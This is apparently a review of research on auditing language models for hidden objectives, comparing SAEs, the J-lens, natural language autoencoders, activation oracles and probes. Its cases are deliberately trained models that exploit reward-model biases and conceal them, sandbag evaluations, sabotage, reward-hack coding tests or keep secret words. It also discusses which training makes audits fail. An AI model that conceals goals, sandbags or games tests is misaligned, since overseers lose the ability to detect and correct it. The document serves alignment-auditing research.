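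A representation can also meet the first condition and fail the second. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may retrieve "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop the model from giving the answer. But the model would write "is" with or without the representation, so "Austin" is an association that becomes useful later.

Hanna and Ameisen found a simple case that meets both conditions, though the model plans only one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". In Qwen3-14B, features for "accountant" were already active at "is". Turning such features off made the model less likely to choose "an" where it was correct, but hardly affected sentences that needed "a", the more common article. The smallest Qwen3 models always chose "a".

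Nainani and colleagues use a stricter test. Suppressing the candidate feature early must change the next token and at least one later token, and must remove the future word from the output. They don't count words that already appear in the prompt, because the model may only be attending to them. Gemma-2-2B failed this test on the carrot couplet but passed it on some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. The model switched between planning and improvising even within a single task, so finding a plan in one place is only weak evidence that there is one in the next.

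An auditor who finds "reward" or "fake" in a readout can first check when the word appears. A word that appears only as the model acts may be a reaction to what it is doing, as with the rigged tool. A word that appears earlier could be part of a plan, but it could also be a retrieved fact or a learned prediction, like "Russian". An intervention is more informative if it changes the steps before the outcome, because steering towards a word can make the model say it without changing a plan. The auditor also has to test specific rival explanations, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they compared the layers at which the two swaps worked.

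These tests are easiest when the researcher knows which planned word to look for. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a hidden goal might influence behaviour without producing a single telltale word. Researchers would then have to trace the causes of a broader action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, and little existing work does this.

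## Auditing a model trained to please its reward model

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders, the J-lens and NLAs to the same model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden reward-seeking objective. Some auditors found clues to the objective in the model's activations, but most of the successful audits relied heavily on its training data.

### How the model acquired its objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how the researchers first generated many documents that looked like blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts. The documents described the 52 invented reward-model biases and attributed them to an invented paper by a research group at the University of Oxford. Some of the biases, such as one against answers that tell the user to see a doctor, were less harmless than the preference for chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained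 Haiku further on the documents, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning, which taught it that reward models really had these biases.

The first stage did not make Haiku exploit them. To do that, the researchers added a second stage, using example conversations and reinforcement learning on 47 of the 52. They trained the model to conceal its motive partly by teaching it that reward models give low scores to answers that admit it, so hiding the objective became another way of pursuing it.

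The model also exploited the five biases left out of the second stage, but it had read about those in the documents. The researchers therefore also described new reward-model biases in the prompt. According to notes on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the model followed these more than it followed similar biases unrelated to reward models. A general habit of following any preference it reads about would not explain that difference.

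The researchers spent months building a model whose hidden objective they could verify. Evan Hubinger, one of them, called it a "somewhat difficult project" in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. That effort may be one reason later studies keep returning to this model.

The documents may also have made the model easier to audit than one that picked up a bad objective by accident. Given an empty prompt, the model wrote about the biases in 2.4 per cent of samples, which one of its makers calls an artefact of the training. The documents also include the claim that language models exploit reward models. Haiku therefore had a written explanation of its own behaviour before it had any behaviour to conceal. A model that learned to exploit its reward model through reinforcement learning alone might have no such explanation for an auditor to find.

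### The blind auditing game

In March 2025, the researchers reported a game in which four teams audited the model without knowing what it had learned. After each team had investigated freely, the organisers showed it one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to give the root cause and list the model's other bad behaviours with the same cause. A correct answer attributed the behaviour to errors in reward models and listed the biases.

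Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and two of these could also use SAEs. The fourth had only the API access an ordinary customer gets. Only the three teams with training data found the model's hidden goal. The fastest was one of the SAE teams, where a single researcher found the documents about reward-model biases in 90 minutes.

Auditors found many oddities in ordinary conversation with the model, but no explanation for them. When they asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, the model said that chocolate added depth of flavour. It gave a better clue when they asked it to rate its own personality, scoring itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy.

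The team with data but no SAEs got a clue about the concealed subject without reading any activations. They wrote the beginning of the model's answer as a private note to itself about what not to mention, then let the model continue. It sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a review of new research, credits this technique with leading the team to the objective.

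All three winners made their breakthrough when they found the small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then read the list of 52 biases, or ask the model for everything it knew about reward-model biases. The model would answer, but only if an auditor knew enough to ask. A suspicious feature or a slip in the model's output pointed them to the subject, and the documents gave them the details for a complete answer.

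The researchers describe access to the data as crucial, because the only team without it failed. But that team also lacked the weights, so it could not have used SAEs either. With only four teams, nobody can tell which of these restrictions made it fail. The researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and they point out that a real model may have no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with it.

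### What the sparse autoencoders contributed

The fastest team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features that were active as the model read it. One of these features was most active on passages from the training documents about reward-model biases, which is how the team found those documents.

This astonished the researchers at first, because they seemed to have extracted information the model had learned but would not output. Then they noticed that simple topic matching might explain the result, since their sentence and the documents are both about AI systems that misbehave. They tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query and doesn't use the audited model's activations. It found the documents just as well when given the same sentence as the query.

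SAEs did better when the researchers started from only a symptom, such as an omelette recipe that includes chocolate. A semantic search for that recipe finds other recipes. But the SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model biases as well as some for cooking. The researchers switched the bias features on and off and established that these features caused the model to add the chocolate.

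This is much stronger evidence than the feature's label alone, because it connects a concept the recipe never mentions to a particular choice in the recipe. The auditor can also use it to find which training documents to read, in a case where a text search fails. But the researchers demonstrated it after the game, when they knew the answer, and they say their work does not establish that interpretability is useful for audits in practice.

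*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, another Anthropic study from the same month, examined this model with the type of transcoder that revealed planned rhymes in Haiku. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, features related to the biases were active in all the assistant's responses, whatever the subject. They were often already active at the "Assistant" token, which comes just before the model's answer.

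An auditor can learn something about the model from a feature that is active in every answer, but not which answers the objective has affected. That is why the omelette example needed a separate intervention. A signal that is always present may also be partly left over from training on the documents.

### Automated auditors

A person can play the game only once without knowing the answer, and four teams are too few to compare methods. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced the human auditors with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Researchers could then run the same audit many times and measure how often each tool led to a correct answer.

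A single agent won 13 per cent of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the win rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both important to winning. In one run, an agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by talking to the model. This was only one of the 52 biases, and the agent still had to find out what connected them.

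Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the 2025 agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text without those documents. An SAE learns features for concepts that occur often in its training text, so one trained without the documents is unlikely to learn a feature for reward-model biases, even if the model represents the concept.

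This limits what an auditor of an ordinary model can learn from the earlier SAE results. The SAE had a clear feature for the hidden objective because its makers had trained it on text that described the objective. If nobody had written such documents, or if the model had pieced the idea together from hints scattered across many texts, the same procedure might not produce that feature.

The researchers also tested their agents on the same game they had used to develop them. They took steps against overfitting, but the win rates may not carry over to other models. The agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person would not, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor as much.

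### "Reward" and "bias" in the word list

The J-lens needs no documents about reward models because its word directions come from the model's own calculations on general text. It listed "reward" and "bias" at the start of this model's answers, even to neutral prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a baseline model without the implanted objective. The test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also included prompts that touched on a subject where the model had a bias, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, and prompts that asked the model about itself.

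Gurnee and colleagues counted how often the two words were among the 25 highest-ranked tokens, across the layers where the lens works well. The counts were highest on prompts that touched on a bias and somewhat lower, but still substantial, on the others. The logit lens found neither word at the same positions in the reward-seeking model.

The baseline rules out one possible explanation, that any version of this assistant would represent "reward" and "bias" when it starts to answer. Nothing in the arithmetic question could suggest these concepts either. So the difference between the two models is real, and the J-lens detects it while the older lens does not.

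It is much less clear that an auditor would have noticed "reward" and "bias". Gurnee and colleagues looked for these two words because they knew what the model was hiding. The top of the list was mostly "ai", "chat", "assistant", "bot" and "prompt", as one would expect from a model about to speak as an AI assistant. People who write about AI assistants often discuss reward and bias too, so an auditor could take the two words for more of the model's general self-description.

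An auditor without a hypothesis must also watch for far more than two words, which makes false alarms more likely. Suppose that any of 100 words would count as suspicious, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in the readout of a model with no hidden goal. If they appear independently, at least one will appear about 63 per cent of the time. The real rates are unknown, but searching for two words chosen in advance avoids this problem.

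An auditor could, without knowing the answer in advance, compare the two models and list every word that appears in one but not the other. Whether this would work depends on how many other words differ between the models, which Gurnee and colleagues do not report. "Reward" and "bias" would be hard to miss if they were almost the only words on the list, but they would again be easy to overlook if there were hundreds.

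The makers of the reward-seeking model could compare it with a version trained without the objective. A real auditor may also lack such a baseline. Developers keep earlier versions of a model, but these differ from the final one in everything it has since learned, most of which is harmless.

Even if the auditor picks out both words, they could mean that the model seeks reward by exploiting biases, that it has read about biased rewards, or that it is trying to avoid bias in its answer, and the list gives no way to tell which. But an auditor with the training data could search it for "reward model bias", an excellent search term that leads almost directly to the invented documents. A blind auditor with the data and a good baseline might well have found the hidden goal this way. Success seems unlikely with only the word list, but Gurnee and colleagues did not run the blind test that would settle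 the question.

### Finding the cause without the documents

An NLA at least produces phrases, which can link "reward" to "bias" and both to a particular behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether this would let an agent find the root cause without any training data. They trained an NLA and an SAE on the same layer, just before the middle of the model, using general text that contained none of the invented documents.

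The researchers first tried the NLA on nine prompts, ranging from "What is your hidden goal?" to a request for an omelette recipe with three ingredients. At the "Assistant" token, its descriptions used terms related to reward-model biases. These terms generally became more common as the NLA's training progressed, with a spike about halfway through that the researchers could not explain. Some descriptions named the Oxford study, even on prompts unrelated to any specific bias.

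Anthropic then built an auditing agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it lacked information about the original game. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an agent with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to the training data found the root cause in 12 to 15 per cent of runs. Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools.

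In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show one of its odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and applied the NLA across the answer. The NLA's descriptions labelled the behaviour as "known reward model biases" or something similar. The SAE had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The SAE did not reliably raise the win rate in any condition.

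This is the best evidence so far that an auditor can discover this objective from activations without first finding the documents. Still, at least 85 per cent of the runs failed. If each run has a 13 per cent chance of success, ten independent runs have about a 75 per cent chance of including at least one success. The auditor would then have to recognise the correct report among eight or nine wrong ones. Combining runs can help, as the 2025 agents' 42 per cent shows, but those agents could check their ideas against the training data.

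The two studies' win rates are not directly comparable because the agents and grading differed. In the NLA study, a report won if it established that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. The researchers added a clause to reward evidence from inside the model after finding that the earlier grading rules gave it too little credit. They checked the new rules against their own marks on 22 reports before grading the full set. The correction was reasonable, but a win in this study required less than the human teams' list of 52 biases. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of biases agents found.

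#### The choice of layer

The NLA's success depended on which layer the researchers applied it to. They chose the layer because *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* had already found a reward-model feature there. When they tried NLAs two thirds of the way through the model, the descriptions often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The earlier study had also found no reward-model features in later layers.

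Two thirds is also the depth that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for the three NLAs in their general evaluations. An auditor who made the same choice here would have seen chocolate and bottled water but missed the explanation. The agents' win rate without training data is therefore partly due to earlier research on the same model, even though the agents were blind. Training NLAs at several layers would reduce the risk of missing the explanation, but it would take considerably more compute.

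#### Where the phrase came from

The verbaliser began as a copy of the reward-seeking model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the documents. Like other systems that describe activations, it could therefore draw on this knowledge instead of the activation. If an activation contained only "chocolate", the verbaliser could detect that and add "a known reward model bias" from its weights.

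The later layer offers some evidence that the NLA did not supply the connection between the biases and reward models from memory. An NLA at that layer still named specific biases, and if it started from the same weights, it could also have made the connection from memory. It did not mention reward models, which suggests that the earlier activations contained something the later ones lacked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training drew out knowledge hidden in the model. That knowledge would be useful to an auditor whether it came from the activations or the NLA's memory, but it would be evidence about what the model represented when it wrote the recipe only if it came from the activations.

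The usual rules for reading NLAs would not always have helped. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* gives their accuracy as about 64 per cent on general topics and 24 per cent on specific quotations or numbers. A careful auditor might therefore have assumed that the NLA made up the Oxford study, when the people who trained the model had invented it.

#### When the agents had training data

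NLAs improved the agents' win rate when the agents could search all the training data. They did not help when the agents could search only the first-stage data, which contained the documents. In that condition, agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA was close to a distraction.

Agents with only this data also did better than agents with everything. Agents seemed to assume that misalignment came from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched the data from those stages when they had it. Much of the game's difficulty is therefore in knowing where to look. NLA output that mentions reward models can correct a wrong assumption about this, which may be why the NLA helped the agents who had more data to search.

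### A public version of the model

Outside researchers could not examine the original Haiku model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, along with its training data. They used the same invented documents but replaced the reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The better answers exploited more of the applicable biases. The model generalised to biases held out of this stage, while a version trained only to imitate the better answers generalised less well.

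To teach the model to hide its objective, the researchers had Claude devise ways of getting it to confess, then trained it to prefer answers that kept the objective hidden. Confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner knew the reward model's biases or wrote the start of the model's reply.

This made the copy harder to question than the original. When Haiku wrote the user's side of a conversation, it revealed information about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples. When it described the assistant in the third person, it did so in 11.4 per cent. Both techniques worked on the Llama model before the concealment training and essentially failed afterwards. They had depended on a gap in the original model's training. The makers of a new model can close that gap, and perhaps an accident of its training can too.

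Sheshadri and colleagues then tried an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model, without the invented documents. They added up each feature's activation at the "assistant" token over many prompts and examined the 20 strongest features. One was active when the model gave a country's population in brackets, used unnecessary decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote, which are all biases from the list. It was also active on the invented documents, including mentions of the Oxford study.

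An SAE trained on general data can have a feature that connects the biases, which seems at odds with the failure of general SAEs on Haiku. But in the ordinary Llama model, this feature is mainly active on chemistry terms and other technical text, and to some extent on text about machine learning. An auditor who labelled it from those passages would probably write "technical content" and not investigate further. The passages that activate it in the audited model would be more useful, since population figures and film recommendations have little in common with chemistry or each other. Sheshadri and colleagues ran no auditing game, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

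### Features that accompany concealment

An independent analysis of the Llama model looked for signs of concealment itself by comparing 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompts, where one answer hid the objective and the other confessed it. When activations were averaged over each answer, 43 of the 65,536 SAE features tested were more active in the concealing answers, under a statistical threshold made strict to allow for the number of features. The difference disappeared when the average included the whole conversation.

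The two answers in each pair contain different words, so SAE feature activations should differ between them regardless of the model's goal. One feature was often active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on praise for the user's question followed by a change of subject. These features may only detect evasive writing, which an auditor could notice by reading the text.

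The ordinary Llama model is a useful control because it has no objective to conceal. When it processed the same answers, the difference for the praise feature was still half as large as in the reward-seeking model. For another feature, which fell short of the strict threshold, the difference was larger in the ordinary model. A third feature showed almost no difference in the ordinary model, so it is a better candidate for something the training introduced. The analysis did not steer or ablate any of these features, so it did not show that any of them plays a role in concealment.

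A follow-up, *When are concealment features learned*, compared the stages of training. The features for stock phrases and for praise hardly differed between the two kinds of answer until the researchers had trained the model to resist questioning, which suggests that they reflect a learned way of deflecting questions. But the praise feature also differed sizeably in the ordinary model, which had received none of this training, and that is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The follow-up also acknowledges that its statistical tests treated the paired answers as independent, so the significance of individual features may change under a test that accounts for the pairing.

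### Audits that include innocent models

The auditors of the reward-seeking model knew that it had a flaw and only had to identify what it was. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a different game in which auditors also had to decide whether anything was wrong. It concerned sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

In the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, one team built five models. Some underperformed on certain evaluations, and the others were decoys that did not sandbag. Either kind could also have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. A second team tried ten methods to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

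Reading transcripts and asking the models to confess achieved very little, because the first team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate weaker models closely. Linear probes did better at first. Some were trained to separate true statements from false ones, and others were trained on transcripts of models told to sandbag. But the first team then used the distracting habits to trigger false positives, and the auditors lost confidence in the probes.

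Further training was the most reliable way to restore a sandbagging model's abilities. Training on a single correct example from the sandbagged test restored full performance in every case. This training also improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. Training on a related test exposed some sandbagging models, but not those that underperformed only selectively.

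The AI Security Institute still considers probes and SAEs promising, though fragile. Its sandbaggers were also artificial, because training had tied their poor performance to a simple condition. A model that had to reason about when to underperform might leave more evidence in its activations. Even so, the game revealed false positives, which the audits of the reward-seeking model could not, because those audits included no models without hidden goals.

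Anthropic later tested its own audits on three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated agent audit the models together. They caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, which made them easier to catch than the reward-seeking model. Two benign models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a method that wrongly flagged a third of innocent models would still clear both 44 per cent of the time.

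## Telling a goal from a trace of training

Suppose researchers train a model on thousands of documents, all about baking cakes. The model predicts this text slightly better if it represents baking all the time, and the training includes no other text that would discourage this. The finished model might then represent baking even while it answers a question about tax law, without having any goal that involves cakes.

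The word "reward" in the reward-seeking model's activations could have the same explanation. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such traces are common in model organisms and easy to read.

### Subtracting the original model

Their method compares a trained model with the model it started from. They ran both on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and recorded the residual stream in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For each position *j*, they calculated the average difference:

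δ(*j*) = average of [*h*_trained(*j*) − *h*_original(*j*)], over all passages

Both models are given the same text, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes much of what they encode about it. Averaging the differences mostly keeps what the training added regardless of the text. The researchers usually learned less about the training from later positions than from the first few.

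The researchers turned the difference into words with the logit lens and with a method called Patchscope, which inserts it into a prompt where each word is followed by a copy of itself. The model continues the pattern by naming whatever the inserted vector represents. They also steered with the difference, adding it at every token while the trained model answered an unrelated question. Training only on sequences of numbers had given one model a preference for cats. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote "a cozy cat coffee". The training text never mentioned cats, so the trace reflected something the model had learned from the text rather than the text itself.

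Minder and colleagues studied 33 organisms and gave the results to an AI agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained to do. The agent could see the differences and ask the models up to five questions, and it identified the broad objective for 91 per cent of the organisms. An agent without the differences identified it for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The first agent got the details right for 30 per cent of the organisms, and was over 30 times as likely to do so as the second.

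However, the pass mark for a broad objective was low enough that an agent could pass without showing that the model believed or wanted anything. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the agent only had to name the topic to pass, and it scored higher if it named particular false facts, such as the wrong oven temperature.

The researchers also compared organisms with the base model, which had no chat training. The agent did about as well, so the narrow training stood out even among the changes made by chat training. Ordinary chat training by itself left few or no detectable traces. An auditor who subtracts one version of a commercial assistant from another will therefore probably get a much weaker signal than these organisms gave.

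To test what the trace does, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the trained model's activation along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. This made the trained model worse at predicting its own training documents. On unrelated text, two of the three models tested improved, and the third changed about as much as it did when the researchers replaced the part along unrelated directions instead. This is what overfitting would produce, with the trace helping the model predict documents like those it trained on but making it worse at predicting other text. An auditor can therefore remove a trace and see an effect without having evidence of a goal.

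### Diluting the training data

If the trace arises because every document shares a subject, adding documents on other subjects should weaken it. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 documents containing false facts with up to 80,000 ordinary ones. One ordinary document for every ten false ones reduced the trace considerably. When there were equal numbers of each, the agents' average score no longer exceeded the pass mark.

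In a small Llama model, the lowest dose of ordinary text reduced the trace to the level of the untrained model, but it also reduced belief in the false facts. Belief fell much less in the Qwen and Gemma models, so most of what made those organisms readable was separate from the belief the researchers had set out to implant.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a quirk's readability in activations tracks how often the model shows it. They built 61 small models with harmless quirks. The quirks were false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to read the quirks from activation differences with activation oracles, steering,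 the logit lens and the J-lens.

In most cases, the easiest model was substantially easier to read than the hardest, although they behaved alike. No training method produced the most readable models in every case. But quirks were often harder to read when the researchers had worked them into the data for a normal stage of training instead of adding a separate stage afterwards. Quirks were generally much harder to read in models that had learned them by imitating another model organism's answers.

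These results suggest that a readout measures both how strongly a model is disposed to do something and how it acquired that disposition. If the readout measured only strength, equally disposed models should give similar readouts. The models had only about a billion parameters, so larger ones may differ.

Mixing in ordinary data has costs of its own. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, advise against adding chat data by default. In the organisms they re-examined, some of the models trained on example conversations mixed with chat data had become worse at conversation, and a judge could more easily tell their written reasoning from the original model's. They recommend preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, followed by averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

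*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*_original + *q* *W*_trained

With *q* = 1, the model keeps everything it learned. Lowering *q* moves it back towards the original, and the researcher looks for a value that preserves the quirk and undoes most of the damage.

Damage to the model can also affect readouts. In 19 model organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). So although narrow training can leave a trace that makes a reading method look better than it is, it can also damage the model and make the method look worse.

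### Four versions of a model that learned to cheat

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens on a model that other researchers had taught to cheat on coding tasks. This is called reward hacking, because the model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The model had four saved versions from different points in its training.

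| Version | Training so far | Deception words on coding prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | Ordinary supervised training only | Essentially none |
| After documents | Synthetic documents describing specific ways to cheat | Already substantial |
| After coding practice | Documents, then reinforcement learning on coding tasks | Strongest |
| After safety training | All of the above, then training for good behaviour | Weaker, but still present |

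During coding practice, the model learned to cheat on a large share of tasks and became misaligned more broadly. After safety training, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when working on coding tasks as an agent.

Gurnee and colleagues gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system and did not mention tests. The other half showed a test and asked for code that would pass it. They counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants appeared among the top ten words in the readout at the start of the answer. The signal was strongest when they made the answer begin with "I" and read the activation at that word.

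One prompt asked for a function to check credit card numbers. The clean baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" dominated the readouts of the other three versions. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no such signal in any version.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret these words as a representation of deceptive intent. The comparison with the clean baseline shows that the training introduced them, and their absence on other prompts rules out the simplest kind of trace, in which the subject of the training is active on every prompt. But the documents were about coding, so a coding request may be enough to activate what the model learned from them.

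The version trained only on the documents had never been rewarded for cheating, yet it already showed much of the signal. This is the main difficulty with interpreting the signal as intent. An auditor who saw "secretly" in a readout could not tell whether a model had practised cheating or had only been trained on documents about it. The version trained only on the documents may still have intended to cheat, because documents describing a behaviour can teach a model to adopt it.

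The signal was also strong on both kinds of prompt, including the kind with no test to cheat on. If it reflected a plan to cheat on the task, it should have depended on whether there was a test. The result fits a standing disposition or a learned association better than a plan.

The best evidence that the signal is linked to the model's disposition is that it grew when the model learned to cheat and shrank when safety training partly corrected the cheating. But coding practice also gave the model much more experience of cheating, which would strengthen a mere association too. This comparison of readouts can't distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would need to remove the words from the model's activations and check whether it cheats less.

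Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-lens could help screen for misalignment introduced by training. This is a reasonable use, since screening only has to identify models that deserve a closer look. Nanda was not particularly impressed by this result, because he suspects that broad misalignment of this kind has a strong direction of its own and is easy to detect.

### Models that keep a secret word

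Secret-word models make it easier to tell a concept the model is using from one that is only present, because researchers can control when the task requires the word. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to play a game like Taboo, giving hints about a word such as "gold" without saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompts nor the training data, so the models had to infer it from example hints. Other models in the study had information about the user's gender but denied having it, or followed an encoded instruction that they would not reveal.

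In an early draft of the work, the researchers trained the Taboo models only on game conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret word and made the interpretability methods unrealistically effective. The researchers then trained new models with ten unrelated chat examples for every example used to teach the secret word.

The methods still worked on the new models in some cases. A small language model acted as auditor and had to guess the secret from a single exchange. When the secret-keeping model was answering ordinary requests, such as for a hint, readouts from the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder improved the guesses in most settings. The same readouts from the original model generally did not improve them.

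The methods were largely ineffective on the Taboo models when the auditor demanded the secret word directly. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse without retrieving the word. If so, the word would be readable when the model needs it and mostly absent otherwise. A concept in use should behave this way, while a constant trace of training would be present in both cases.

The most effective technique was to write the beginning of a confession and let the model continue it. This revealed the user's gender or the encoded instruction more than 90 per cent of the time, without using activations.

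#### A trace that probes find and oracles miss

In *When activation oracles learn not to read*, Bersia and Gaintseva looked for secret words while the model responded to unrelated prompts, such as "What is 15 times 27?". They trained 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, four for each of five words. Some versions gave hints and others refused to reveal anything. They trained half of the versions only on game data, and the other half on game data plus an equal amount of ordinary chat.

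Linear probes identified the secret word from activations on these prompts with 98 to nearly 100 per cent accuracy, depending on the layer. Guessing would give about 17 per cent, because the probes chose among six options, the five words and the original model. Every activation oracle the researchers tried on the same prompts, including one trained on the original model, named the word in 0 per cent of cases.

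Bersia and Gaintseva conclude only that the training leaves a persistent trace from which a probe can tell the models apart. They do not conclude that the model keeps representing "moon" while it multiplies and that the oracles fail to detect it. The secret has no use in a multiplication. The probes were also trained and tested on activations from the same 20 models, so they could succeed by recognising each model from any stable difference, whether or not it had anything to do with the moon.

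A fairer test would be to train the probe on some of the "moon" models and test it on another. The researchers ran a similar test on the other kinds of prompt, where the probes transferred well, but not on the off-topic prompts. Even a successful transfer would need careful interpretation, because models with the same word share training examples and could have picked up the same quirks from them.

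Some of the trace seems to concern the word itself. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the trained models' and applied the logit lens to the difference. In the hint-giving models trained only on the game, "moon" ranked about 350th of about 152,000 tokens on off-topic prompts, and "leaf" and "wave" ranked in the 700s. These ranks are much higher than chance but too low for an auditor to notice. When half the training data was ordinary, the best of the five words ranked about 8,000th, which agrees with the finding that ordinary data dilutes a trace.

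#### Oracles with blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva also found that training an oracle on activations from the model under suspicion can make the oracle worse at finding the secret. This matters to auditors because such training seems a sensible way to teach the oracle how that model represents things.

They tested this on the hint-giving models trained only on the game, using activations from the hints. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret did so 71 per cent of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35 per cent. When the hint-giving models had also been trained on ordinary chat, the rates were much closer, at about 78, 73 and 66 per cent in the same order.

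A probable explanation is that the secret was present in all the activations the oracle saw during training but never helped it answer a training question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. Probes could still recover the word from the oracle's own activations, so the information did reach it. When the researchers undid the oracle's training in a band of middle layers, the probability it gave the right word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

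The blind spot depends on which model the oracle was trained on, not on which model is being studied. When the oracles were applied to a model with two secrets, the one trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a probability of 1 per cent, compared with 6 per cent from the one trained on the original model. The oracle trained on a "moon" model gave "leaf" a normal probability but gave "moon" less than half of its usual probability. An auditor would therefore do better with an oracle trained on the model as it was before the suspect training, because an oracle trained on the suspect model may be the least likely to report a concept that is always active.

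### AuditBench

The studies so far each used only a few kinds of hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and writing code that works only on the test cases.

The researchers trained each behaviour into a model in two ways. One method trained the model on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. The other trained it on 40,000 documents about invented evaluations that had revealed the behaviour. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. The milder method trained a model only to imitate evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

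An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. Across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, compared with 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

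The tools that read or changed activations followed the same pattern. On the easiest models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the milder method, and lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

Activation tools helped most where the training included a written description of the behaviour, which is where a trace of that description would be strongest. However, models trained on documents were also more willing to confess, so they may be easier to audit by any method. The ordinary conversations in the other training set may also have diluted the trace in models trained on it.

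The way the tools worked may also have favoured traces. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle all read activations from 50 generic prompts. A concept that is active regardless of context would show up in those activations, but one that the model uses only in particular situations might not. For example, one model gave purely positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the activation tools helped the agent discover this. A tool that made the model write the user's side of conversations did help, because the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

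Activation tools had some clear successes. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But two tools that used only text succeeded in 15.

Overall, the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tool had a second model write many opening passages for the target to continue as plain text. It raised the success rate from 35.5 per cent with chat alone to 58 per cent. The researchers conclude that activation tools can help on some models but the agent does best with tools that work from text.

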